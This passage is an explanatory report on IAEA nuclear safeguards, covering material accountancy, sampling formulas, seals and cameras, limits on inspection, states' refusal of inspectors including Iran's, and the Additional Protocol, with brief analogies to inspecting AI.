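Under Miller's formula, inspectors could detect smaller losses if a plant processed less plutonium between inventories. At 1% uncertainty, the smallest detectable loss stays below 8 kg only if the plant processes less than about 240 kg between inventories. Miller's large plant processes that much in twelve days. He found that weekly inventories would be enough to detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of such a plant takes about a week, because the staff have to clean out the equipment and measure what they find, so weekly inventories would leave no time to run the plant.

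Engineers therefore developed near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. This makes frequent balances possible, but the estimates are less accurate than a proper inventory. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A plant that closed a balance every week and tested each one at a 5% false-alarm rate would have two or three false alarms a year.

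Near-real-time accountancy performed poorly at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant. In 2001 the plant's operator and Euratom officials described the system as fully operational. According to Lyman, a pipe then leaked for about nine months, until the spring of 2005, and released dissolved fuel containing 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The accounting staff noticed an unusual shipper/receiver difference eight months after the leak began, and took another month to establish the cause. They still noticed the problem before anyone monitoring the safety instruments, several of which were broken. But eight months far exceeds the one-month detection goal, even though nobody was trying to hide the loss.

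Better instruments have also helped less than their designers hoped. A plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan started up in 1988, and by 1994 its material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. The operator thought the plutonium was powder stuck inside its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle the material, and worked with an American laboratory on a detector that could measure it in place. The detector's uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg of the 69 kg, so the IAEA could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity even if the operator's explanation was correct. The agency wanted the glove boxes cut open, but the operator refused until an American pressure group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg.

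In January 2003, Japan announced that the reprocessing plant on the same site had measured 206 kg less plutonium on arrival since 1977 than the reactors should have sent. A few months later, it said that 106 kg of this had gone out with liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into another element and 12 kg remained in the fuel's discarded metal cladding, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

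These cases count against the system because the agency could not promptly show that no plutonium had been stolen. Lyman does not claim that any was. He was writing in 2005 about plants that were mostly already old, and newer ones have more automatic monitoring. But the standard uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing was 1% in 1990, and it is still 1% in the IAEA's 2022 glossary. Measurement may have improved anyway, since the standard describes what plants ought to achieve and some may do better, but the agency does not officially expect a much better balance.

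The monitoring system at Rokkasho was the most advanced in use when Lyman wrote, but he found no report claiming that it could meet the detection goals. Its designers credited its success mostly to "open and full cooperation" among Japan, the operator and the agency. Lyman objects that safeguards matter most where a state does not cooperate. The IAEA also shared the operator's on-site laboratory to save money, which created an opportunity for tampering.

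The strongest defence of safeguards at such plants is that a thief has to get the plutonium past cameras and radiation detectors at the exits, as well as avoid detection through the material balance. Detection is therefore more likely than the balance alone would suggest, though nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

### Checking a sample

The material balance relies on the operator's figures. If an operator takes 8 kg of plutonium and reports the remaining amounts accurately, the loss appears as material unaccounted for, though measurement error may hide it. If the operator instead reports the containers as still full, the books balance, and inspectors can discover the theft only by measuring the containers that are missing plutonium.

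In the earlier example, suppose the plant really had 506 kg at the end of the year but declared 514 kg. The operator's balance would show 6 kg missing. If inspectors measured everything accurately themselves, they would find 14 kg missing, well above the alarm level.

They cannot measure everything, so they take a sample. The operator gives them a list of every item and a map of where each one is, preferably the day before. They sort the items into groups of a similar kind and choose some from each group at random. The number to check in a group is

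n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of items, β is the chance of missing every falsified item that the agency is willing to accept, and d is the number of items that a diverter would have to falsify. To find d, the inspectors divide the amount they want to be able to detect by the average amount in each item, and round up.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. Anyone who wanted 8 kg would have to empty ten of them, so d is 10. If the agency accepts a 5% chance of missing all ten, inspectors have to check 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or about 259 cans, roughly a quarter of the store.

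Larger cans require more checks. If each held 4 kg, the diverter would need only two, and inspectors would have to check 777. Accepting a lower chance of detection greatly reduces the number. The IAEA's glossary uses 50% as an example for fresh reactor fuel, and at that level, with ten empty cans, 67 checks are enough. A government deciding whether to cheat might well find even odds of exposure unattractive.

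A diverter might take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 cans instead of emptying any. Inspectors would then need to open only 30 cans to be 95% sure of picking one that the diverter had touched. But they would also have to notice that it was 10% short, and a quick radiation reading might show only that the can contained plutonium. Inspectors therefore give many items a quick test for missing or dummy contents, and weigh a smaller number or send samples to a laboratory to look for small shortfalls.

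The formula assumes that the measurements are accurate and that the items stay where they are. It works for any countable items, including AI chips, but it fails if someone can replace an empty can with a full one after the inspectors announce which cans they will check. A state could also borrow material from another plant for the length of a visit.

Short-notice random inspections make this kind of trick more difficult. The IAEA uses them widely at plants that make reactor fuel, according to its 2014 guide for states. The operator declares what has arrived and what it is about to ship, normally every day, through a secure electronic mailbox. It must then keep those items on site for an agreed period, usually one to three working days, during which inspectors may arrive. The operator doesn't know when it makes a declaration whether anyone will check it, so it has a good reason to tell the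 truth every day. This system takes far fewer inspector-days than watching every shipment.

### Seals and cameras

Inspectors don't need to remeasure a container if they can show that nobody has opened or moved it since they last measured it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge and maintains it with seals, cameras and other instruments that keep working after the inspectors leave.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. The simpler kind is a wire or fibre-optic loop closed by a seal with its own number and unique markings, which inspectors replace after use. The electronic kind monitors a loop continuously, records each opening and closing, and protects its records with cryptography. Inspectors can reuse it and sometimes read it remotely. With both kinds, they must also examine the loop and the container, because someone could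 get in through a hole in the container and leave the seal intact.

Seals are useful at power reactors because nobody can inspect the fuel in the core between refuellings, which are now about 18 months apart at many reactors. Inspectors seal the closed reactor, and at the annual check they rely on the seal and the list of fuel loaded. They check the core itself when the operator next opens the reactor.

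Cameras cover places where things have to move, such as the pond where a reactor's spent fuel cools. Other instruments count fuel bundles as they leave a reactor, measure its power or detect radiation passing through a doorway. Some of these send encrypted data to the agency. The IAEA's guide describes one case where inspectors used to be present throughout every transfer of spent fuel to dry storage. If the crane broke down, they had to wait days or weeks, or go home and come back. The agency replaced this constant presence with cameras, remote monitoring and unannounced visits, which saved money for the agency, the state and the operator.

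For many years, some of the IAEA's remote equipment was unreliable. Sokolski cites an internal IAEA audit of May 2005, which found twelve camera blackouts of more than 30 hours over the preceding six years. The agency learned of each blackout only when inspectors collected the recordings, every 90 days. With most of its remote sensors at the time, it could not check from day to day whether they were switched on. The agency now favours systems that regularly transmit data about their own condition, so that it can spot a failure or tampering early. These systems deal with the problem where they exist, but a state has to agree to remote transmission.

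When the agency finds a broken seal or a gap in a camera's recording, it measures the material again to determine whether any is missing. Neither proves a loss, because workers break seals by accident and cameras can fail or be blocked by a parked crane. To remeasure the material, the agency needs access to it and must know where it is, so a long loss of continuity of knowledge, such as the one in Iran, is very hard to recover from.

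### How much inspecting is allowed?

The agency cannot make up for poor measurements with unlimited inspections, because paragraphs 79 and 80 of INFCIRC/153 cap routine inspection at each kind of site. In these limits, a person-day is one inspector with access for up to eight hours, and E is again the larger of inventory and annual throughput, in effective kilograms.

| Site | Maximum routine inspection a year |
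|---|---|
| Any site with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

A factory that turns 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% into fuel each year handles 800 effective kilograms, so its limit is 420 person-days of inspection a year. Miller's large reprocessing plant, which handles about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, could receive up to about 2,600 person-days, enough for seven inspectors to be there every day.

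The limit rises with the square root of a plant's size, so a plutonium plant four times as large gets at most twice the inspection, which spreads inspectors thinly at the biggest plants. Inspectors can spend one person-day for every half-kilogram of plutonium at a plant that handles 225 kg a year, but only one for every 2.9 kg at Miller's plant. The formula makes some sense as a rule about cost, because reading a gauge takes no longer when more plutonium flows past it.

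In practice, money is often the tighter limit. The 2,600 person-days allowed at that one plant would be more than twice the roughly 1,200 the agency used each year for all of Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states after the two inspectorates began to share their work. According to Sokolski's figures, the separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from 20 tonnes in 1984 to 120 tonnes in 2004 and 420 tonnes in 2019. Over the same period, the agency's verification budget grew from about $70 million to $150 million and then to $160 million. Tonnage is a crude measure of inspectors' workload, because plutonium in a sealed vault needs little checking, whatever the quantity, while plutonium that a plant is turning into powder needs a great deal.

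## Who may be an inspector, and when can a state refuse one?

Before an IAEA official can inspect a nuclear plant, the agency's Board must approve the official as an inspector, and the country with the plant must accept that person. The country can later withdraw its acceptance without giving a reason. Iran has done so several times, most seriously in September 2023, when it removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors who worked there.

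### Recruitment, training and approval

Inspectors are IAEA employees. Under the agency's Statute, the Director General, who runs the agency, must put competence and integrity first when hiring and then try to recruit from as many countries as possible. Staff may not take instructions from any government, including their own, or reveal industrial secrets they learn at work.

Recruiting from many countries is difficult for the most technical jobs. Only a few countries enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on a large scale, so most people who know these plants well come from those countries. Some of them are also the harshest critics of the governments the agency most needs to inspect.

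New inspectors start with the six-month introductory course, but they learn much of the job later. The agency broadened its training in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996), a report to its member states, the IAEA expected about 100 inspectors to have learned environmental sampling, the collection of dust, soil or water that might hold traces of undeclared nuclear material, by the end of that September. It was also preparing courses on no-notice inspections and on checking the design of closed plants. By its 1997 report of the same title, the regular programme included environmental sampling, observational skills and the signs of a weapons programme.

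Besides comparing containers with a list, inspectors with this training may notice a pipe with no obvious purpose or a workshop too well equipped for its declared use. A course can teach some of this skill, but most of it probably comes from having seen many similar plants, so experienced inspectors are hard to replace.

The Board then has to approve the official as a safeguards inspector. The Board chooses 13 of its members, and the General Conference of all member states elects the other 22, according to NTI's *IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). The Board generally meets five times a year, so a newly trained official may have to wait for the next meeting. Approval alone does not admit the official to any country. The agency also has to go through designation, the procedure by which an official becomes an inspector for a particular state.

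### Designation under INFCIRC/153

Suppose the agency wants a Finnish chemist to join its inspectors for another country. Under paragraph 85 of INFCIRC/153, the Director General writes to that country's government with her name, nationality, qualifications, grade and other relevant details. The government has 30 days to say whether it accepts her. If it does, the Director General may designate her and informs the government of the designation. If it objects, paragraph 9 requires the agency to propose someone else.

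The 30-day limit has little force. The model text, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, sets no consequence for missing the deadline, and the Director General can designate only officials whom the state has accepted. A government can therefore keep the chemist out just as effectively by ignoring the letter as by refusing her, and it avoids an open argument.

Even after accepting an inspector, the government can object to her "at any other time after a designation has been made". The Director General must then withdraw her designation and immediately inform the government. The agency has to describe its candidate in some detail, but the model text doesn't require the government to give a reason or any notice when it objects.

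A government could also time its objection to disrupt a visit. When the agency announces an inspection, it must name the inspectors, so the government knows a day or a week ahead who is coming. Nothing in INFCIRC/153 stops the government from objecting then. The agency could send other inspectors the government had already accepted, but only if enough of them had the right skills. It therefore needs a large pool of designated inspectors for any country with a big nuclear programme.

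The rules are firmer when a safeguards agreement is new. The agency and the state should complete the first designations within 30 days of the agreement's entry into force, if possible. If they can't, the agency designates inspectors temporarily to check plant designs and the state's initial report. This prevents a government from using the procedure to delay the first inspections indefinitely.

Later on, the agency's only remedy is to go to the Board. Under paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153, the Director General can refer a state to the Board for "repeated refusal" that would impede inspections, and the Board then considers "appropriate action". A government can dispute both conditions. It can remove ten inspectors in one letter and claim that it has refused only once. It can also claim that it has not impeded inspections if it leaves enough inspectors to cover every visit, even if those inspectors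 know much less about its plants. INFCIRC/153 does not specify how many refusals are too many or what action would be appropriate.

### What changes when silence means yes

The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997, changes the default to acceptance. Under Article 11, the Director General notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, and the official becomes an inspector for that state unless it rejects them within three months. Article 12 sets a deadline for issuing the visa.

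| | INFCIRC/153 | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 30 days from receipt | Three months from receipt, which the text sets at seven days after the agency posts the notice |
| Effect of silence | The official cannot inspect in that state | The official can inspect in that state |
| Objection after designation | At any time | At any time |
| Visa | "As quickly as possible" | Within one month of a request; valid for at least a year, for repeated visits where needed, and renewable |

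The new deadline is about three times as long as the old one, but a state that misses it is treated as having accepted the inspector, whereas under INFCIRC/153 it could block one by failing to reply. Because the Protocol requires a state to tell the agency when it objects, a government that refuses many inspectors will leave a record that the Director General could show to the Board.

The change also saves a lot of correspondence. With roughly 275 field inspectors and 182 states under comprehensive agreements, the agency would need about 50,000 separate acceptances to be able to send any inspector to any state. It doesn't need nearly that many, but even a tenth would mean waiting for 5,000 replies. When the IAEA proposed simpler designation in 1996, it described the change as a way to deploy its resources more efficiently, which seems fair. The new default mostly removes delays by governments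 that have no real objection, and does very little to stop a government that is determined to keep an inspector out.

That government can still withdraw its acceptance, because the Protocol leaves the existing safeguards agreement in force wherever the two are compatible. The U.S. government relied on this point when it asked the Senate to approve the U.S. Protocol. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an analysis that Secretary of State Colin Powell submitted, praises the "improved procedures" for designation and visas, and says the United States had voluntarily followed similar ones for several years. But it says the United States keeps the right to withdraw acceptance of inspectors "as needed".

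Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states share a single right to refuse inspectors. Under the *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement* (Centre for International Law copy), the IAEA notifies both the Community and the states, but only the Community can reject an official. A government that dislikes an inspector must therefore persuade the Community to reject that person, which makes a refusal out of spite less likely. But a single rejection would keep the inspector out of every country under the agreement.

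### Visas, immunities and escorts

A state could accept an inspector and then take months to issue a visa. A single-entry visa, even if issued promptly, can also spoil a short-notice inspection, because the application warns the government that an inspector is coming. The Protocol's multiple-entry visas remove this warning. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States* lists the simpler visa process among the changes that help the agency inspect at short notice.

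A month is still a long wait for a visa if the evidence could disappear. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which has not come into force, states would have to issue visas within 48 hours of an application from an inspector already on the accepted list. Those inspectors would be looking for signs of a nuclear explosion, some of which fade within days or weeks. IAEA inspectors mostly check material that should still be there a month later, and the agency can get their visas well before it plans a visit.

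Inspectors also need legal protection, since a government could otherwise arrest them or seize their samples. Paragraph 10 of INFCIRC/153 applies the IAEA's general agreement on privileges and immunities to any state that has joined it. Under that agreement, a state may not prosecute inspectors for what they say or do in their work, arrest or detain them while they are on duty, or seize their papers. A state that hasn't joined must give inspectors enough protection to work effectively, and may not get better terms than the states that have joined. The immunity is for the agency's benefit, and the Director General can waive it if it would obstruct justice.

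The state has protections too. It can send escorts with the inspectors, and paragraph 87 requires inspectors to avoid affecting safety or delaying the work. The ban on inspectors operating the plant makes sense because someone who visits a few times a year could easily cause an accident, and responsibility for the plant has to stay with the people who run it. But the ban also makes the agency depend on the operator's cooperation for even simple checks.

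Rules about escorts can also protect a company from its own government. International inspectors visit US chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US Code, as republished by CustomsMobile, requires an FBI agent to accompany each visit but bars employees of the environmental and workplace-safety regulators from doing so. Companies would presumably cooperate less if an international inspection could lead to a domestic fine.

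A government can also limit what individual inspectors see without rejecting any of them. The United States and the IAEA have agreed on measures to protect secrets during visits under the U.S. Protocol, such as covering equipment and logging off computers. According to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* analysis, only individual inspectors may enter certain parts of a site in exceptional cases. The rest of the team then has to rely on what those inspectors report.

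### Iran's refusals

Iran has used its right to refuse inspectors more openly than any other country. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, so the older rules for designating inspectors apply.

In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme, Iran barred 38 inspectors, reportedly because of their nationalities. The IAEA replied that it still had enough designated inspectors to do its work. This was reassuring but made it hard for the agency to claim that Iran had impeded inspections.

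In June 2010 Iran barred two more inspectors, accusing them of wrongly reporting that equipment had disappeared from a laboratory in Tehran. The agency defended the inspectors, rejected Iran's reason, and complained that repeated objections to people with experience of Iran's facilities were hampering its work. The episode is troubling because the inspectors lost their access over something they had reported. Other inspectors could conclude that reporting a finding that embarrassed Iran might end their work there.

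Iran cancelled another inspector's accreditation in autumn 2019, after she set off an alarm at the entrance to the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran said the alarm had detected traces of explosive material, which the agency disputed. The authorities also briefly prevented her from leaving the country. The agency called this unacceptable, since an inspector who cannot leave freely has little immunity in practice.

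Iran made the most damaging refusal on 16 September 2023, when it withdrew the designations of several inspectors, having removed another shortly before. That week the United States, Britain, France and Germany had led a call at the Board for Iran to cooperate immediately, including by explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites. In the *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023), Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that Iran had effectively removed about one third of the core group of most experienced inspectors designated for the country. Those removed had unique knowledge of enrichment technology and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants.

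According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023), a diplomat in Vienna told reporters that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and that there were no American or British ones left to remove. The account comes from one unnamed person, but it fits the timing. If it is correct, Iran chose which inspectors to remove by nationality, in response to their governments' actions at the Board.

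Grossi conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the withdrawals, but he called them disproportionate and unprecedented, and said that they affected inspections in "a direct and severe way". "Unprecedented" is easier to defend as a description of the expertise lost than of the number of inspectors, since Iran had barred 38 people in 2007. The agency said in 2007 that it could carry on as normal, but it did not say so this time. Two months later, Grossi still called the decision a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

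The Board achieved little. In June 2024 it called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals, but Iran did not. That November Iran offered to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors, then declined to accept them after the Board passed another resolution criticising it over the wider dispute. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which withdrew its remaining inspectors from the country in early July. Since then, arguments about whether inspectors can reach the damaged sites have overshadowed the dispute over individual inspectors.

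### Should a state be able to refuse an inspector?

Governments would probably not have accepted international inspection without some control over who came. *A Negotiating History of the Composition of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes how the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, set up in 1946, spent six years in almost fruitless debate over how much access inspectors would have and what they could measure. The IAEA later succeeded partly because it asked for less. If getting safeguards into more than 180 countries depended partly on letting states refuse inspectors, the concession may have been worthwhile.

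The fear of spying is also reasonable. In the 1990s a separate UN commission searched Iraq for banned weapons, using many experts on loan from governments. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and American officials confirmed much of the story. IAEA inspectors are less exposed to pressure from their home governments because the agency employs them, but a former colleague at home might still ask one for information. An inspector at an enrichment plant could also learn things useful to a competitor or to another country's weapons programme.

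INFCIRC/153 has other protections against leaks. The agency may share what its inspectors learn only with its Board and with staff who need it, and a state can insist that inspectors study its most sensitive designs on its own premises. But a government that doesn't trust the agency to enforce these rules will want a safeguard of its own, and refusing an inspector is the simplest one available.

The inspectors a state has most reason to fear are often the ones the agency most needs. Someone who has worked with centrifuges for twenty years will learn more from a walk through an enrichment plant than a beginner would, and is also more likely to notice something wrong. Since few countries have enrichment industries, a government that refuses inspectors from three or four of them can keep out much of the agency's expertise without ever mentioning expertise as a reason. An AI inspectorate would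 have the same problem if its best candidates came from the developers' competitors.

A country can also do this gradually. If it removed a third of the remaining experienced inspectors on each of three occasions, and the agency could replace them only with beginners, less than 30% of the original group would remain. The agency would still have the same number of inspectors, and each removal would be permissible on its own. But the agency trains few new inspectors each year, and none of them would know the plant as well as the people they replaced.

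Seals and cameras reduce the damage from losing experienced inspectors, because they work the same way whoever installs them. Samples go to laboratories outside the country. Paragraph 9 does not prevent a barred inspector from studying Iran's records and camera recordings in Vienna, or from telling the next team what to look for. An agency that has lost its best inspectors for a country can therefore still count the declared material there, but it will be worse at noticing an unexpected change at a plant, or at knowing what else to ask when an operator explains one.

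The case for letting a state refuse an inspector before designation is much stronger than the case for letting it remove one later without giving a reason. An early refusal gives the state some control over who enters its plants, and the agency loses only a candidate. With a later removal, the agency loses someone who knows the plants, and the state can use the removal to punish an inspector for a finding or a foreign government for its vote. A state sometimes needs to remove an inspector, for example if it discovers that the person is passing secrets to a foreign company, but it could explain that to the agency in confidence.

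The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules of this kind. A state may object to an inspector it has already accepted, but it must give its reason in writing, and the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state receives notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone named for that visit. Under such rules, Iran could still have removed the French and German inspectors in 2023, but it would have had to give a reason for each, and the agency would have had a month to send them back to the enrichment plants and brief their replacements.

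## What did the Additional Protocol add?

The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA look for nuclear material that a government has never declared, by giving the agency more information about the country's nuclear industry and access to more places. The IAEA's members negotiated the model text after discovering in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Each state chooses whether to sign a protocol.

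### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a United Nations commission uncovered a large weapons programme there. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a memorandum for the US Congress, says the programme had gone virtually undetected despite annual inspections. Some of the work took place in buildings next to those inspectors visited. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from a US government laboratory, reports that people at the time mainly blamed the safeguards system itself, though the agency could also have applied it better.

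Paragraph 76 of INFCIRC/153 confines routine inspectors to agreed strategic points, so an inspector who had finished counting fuel in one building had no routine right to enter the next. The agency could have requested a special inspection, but it needed a reason to do so and knew very little about Iraq's activities outside the declared facilities. States did not have to report research that used no nuclear material, or factories that made nuclear equipment. More accurate measurements at the declared sites would not have helped much, because most of Iraq's programme was not in the accounts.

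### Correct or complete?

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Suppose a state declares 500 kg of plutonium at two plants, and inspectors find 500 kg there, so the declaration is correct. If the state also has 20 kg at a hidden third plant, the declaration is incomplete, but no measurement at the first two plants would reveal this.

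Inspectors can check the correctness of a declaration by working through the places it lists. They have no list of undeclared places, so they can only search for signs of them and become more confident as they fail to find any. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, conceded in 1995 that no system could give absolute assurance. Such searches can still be informative. In 2003, the agency told the Security Council that it could not prove a negative in Iraq but had searched for signs of a revived weapons programme and found none, which turned out to be right.

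Lawyers disagree about whether the agency already had the authority to check completeness before the Additional Protocol. Laura Rockwood, who worked on safeguards in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, argues in Arms Control Today's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that it did. In her view, the Protocol supplied better tools for a duty that already existed. Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities. The drafters rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material the state had reported. She adds that the Board and the General Conference confirmed this reading between 1991 and 1993, in decisions on South Africa, Romania and North Korea, before anyone had drafted a protocol.

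Dan Joyner, a legal scholar, calls this revisionist in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood*. He points out that paragraph 2 applies safeguards "in accordance with the terms" of the agreement, and that nearly all of those terms concern declared material. The exception is the special inspection, which normally needs the state's consent. He thinks it makes no sense for negotiators to grant a broad power and then write procedures for only half of it. He also denies that the Board can settle the question, because a safeguards agreement is a treaty between the agency and one state, and the Board represents only the agency. He quotes the IAEA's official history, which describes the 1971 system as largely an audit of the state's accounts.

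Rockwood has the better argument about the text, mainly because the drafters considered the narrower wording and rejected it. Joyner is right that the agency concentrated on declared material in practice for twenty years, and Rockwood concedes this. Both accept that the agency may request a special inspection if it suspects that something is missing. They disagree about whether it may look for grounds for suspicion, and whether it may withhold a favourable conclusion until the state has answered its questions. This matters most in countries with no Additional Protocol in force, such as Iran. On Joyner's reading, these countries can avoid most scrutiny of undeclared activities by declining to sign.

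### What states declare under the Protocol

In December 1993 the IAEA's Secretariat, its staff under the Director General, began a reform called Programme 93+2. The Secretariat separated the ideas it could carry out under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. A committee with representatives of 61 states turned the second group into a model protocol between July 1996 and April 1997.

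Article 2 lists what a state must declare. Most of these declarations are general descriptions and need much less detail than nuclear material accounts.

| Subject | What the state declares | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | A map of each site, and the use and contents of every building on it | Within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, then updated by 15 May each year |
| Research | The location and general nature of government-backed work on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material | As above |
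| Manufacturing | The scale of operations wherever anyone carries out one of 15 listed activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes | As above |
| Mining | The location, status and capacity of uranium mines and concentration plants | As above |
| Future plans | Approved plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years | As above |
| Trade | Each export of listed nuclear equipment, with its quantity and destination | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |

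The agency learns most by comparing these declarations with each other and with other information. Suppose one country reports that it has exported equipment for a reprocessing plant, but the buyer has declared neither such a plant nor a plan to build one. The agency can ask the buyer to confirm the import, which the buyer must do within 60 days, and then ask what the equipment is for. A government that wanted to hide the purchase would also need its supplier's government not to report the export. In the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* analysis, Colin Powell told the president that declarations this broad make the early stages of a weapons programme substantially harder to conceal.

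States accepted the new declarations only after narrowing them. The Secretariat had proposed that states report both imports and exports, and that the agency verify those reports. Under the Protocol, states routinely report only exports of listed equipment, and the agency does not systematically check the reports. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the lists contain no dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. A state also need only make "every reasonable effort" to describe private research that uses no nuclear material, and only where the research concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste.

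Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, considers these gaps serious. In *IAEA Safeguards* (2008), he warns that the agency has no routine way to learn where a state keeps sensitive equipment that it made itself or removed from a dismantled plant. He also wants both the exporting and the importing state to report every transfer. His example is a 1998 contract under which a Russian supplier was to provide Iran with laser enrichment equipment for an undeclared site. Agency experts later judged that the system could have produced highly enriched uranium if the supplier had delivered all of it.

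### Where inspectors may now go

Complementary access is the Protocol's name for visits to places beyond those open to routine inspection. The agency needs different grounds for different places.

| Place | Grounds for a visit | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | To check that there is no undeclared material or activity | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
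| Declared mines, and declared stocks of uranium or thorium outside normal accounting | As above | Look around, take samples, count and measure material, examine records |
| Decommissioned nuclear plants | To confirm that the plant can no longer be used | As on a nuclear site |
| Declared research and manufacturing locations away from nuclear sites | To resolve a question or an inconsistency in the declarations | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
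| Any other location the agency names | As above | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples leave the question open |

If a state cannot provide access to the last two kinds of place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way. A government might, for example, have no legal power to make a private owner open a building. The state has no such alternative on a nuclear site, so the Protocol addresses what went wrong in Iraq.

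The agency must normally give 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what the inspectors will do. Inspectors already at a site for another inspection can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours is very little time to dismantle a row of centrifuges. A day may be enough to remove some smaller equipment, but removing every trace of uranium is much harder.

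Handling uranium or plutonium releases microscopic particles that settle on floors, walls and clothing. Environmental sampling can pick these up, for example by wiping a surface with a cloth. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to no more than 5%, particles enriched to 60% need an explanation. The agency began sampling declared plants under its existing authority. By the end of June 1997, it had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and, in 26 states, at 39 hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling very radioactive material by remote control. Inspectors could compare later samples with the baseline and with what the state said it was doing.

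The Protocol extended sampling to undeclared places. In June 2025, the head of the IAEA said that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran during complementary access in 2019 and 2020, when Iran was applying its Protocol voluntarily. Such a find shows that uranium has been present, but not who brought it or why, so the agency still needs the state to explain it. Computation leaves no such particles, so AI inspectors would have to look for other traces.

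The agency must not try to verify the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors can't visit every declared workshop in turn, as they might check every container in a store. This spares states a large new burden of inspection and the agency a task it could not afford. The restriction does little harm on nuclear sites, because inspectors may choose any building and the state cannot predict which one. It is a greater weakness at factories and research centres elsewhere, which inspectors can visit only to resolve a question or inconsistency. A false declaration about a factory could go undetected for years if it agreed with everything else the agency knew.

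If the agency has a question, it must give the state a chance to answer before it asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It may not draw any conclusion until the state has had that chance. It must report its results on the question to the state within 30 days of establishing them.

Kerr and Nikitin explain that if a state refuses access, the Director General can call for a special inspection, which may need the Board's approval. They add that the agency may visit military sites under both kinds of agreement. But the Protocol does not give inspectors a general right to interview people or see a state's purchasing records. Goldschmidt contrasts this with the IAEA's Statute, which provides for access "at all times to all places and data and to any person" as necessary. He says the Secretariat has not felt able to use that power in practice.

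Goldschmidt proposes that the Security Council agree in advance to impose wider access, for a limited time, on any state that the IAEA has found in breach and that is not cooperating. He hopes this would stop governments from relying on a friendly permanent member to protect them. The wider powers seem well suited to such cases. But each case would still require a new resolution, and a permanent member that had promised to support one could change its mind.

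### How does managed access work?

Article 7 of the Protocol requires the agency to arrange managed access if a state requests it to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information that would help someone build a weapon. However, the arrangements may not stop inspectors from doing what they need to do to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

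Inspectors at a fuel plant for a routine inspection might ask to see a building that the state has declared as a workshop, to check that nobody is enriching uranium there. The plant's owner might be developing a new coating for reactor fuel in that building and want to keep the recipe secret.

The visit might go like this:

1. The inspectors give two hours' written notice, and the state asks for managed access.
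2. The owner covers the coating machine, switches off the computer screens and locks away the laboratory notebooks.
3. The inspectors walk through the whole building. They look for rows of similar machines joined by pipes, and for the kind of power supply that centrifuges need.
4. They take radiation readings around the covered machine and wipe the floor, the door handles and the ventilation grilles.
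5. If the cover could hide a centrifuge, they ask to see part of the machine or to measure it.
6. A laboratory analyses the samples, and the agency compares the results with the uranium that the plant has declared.

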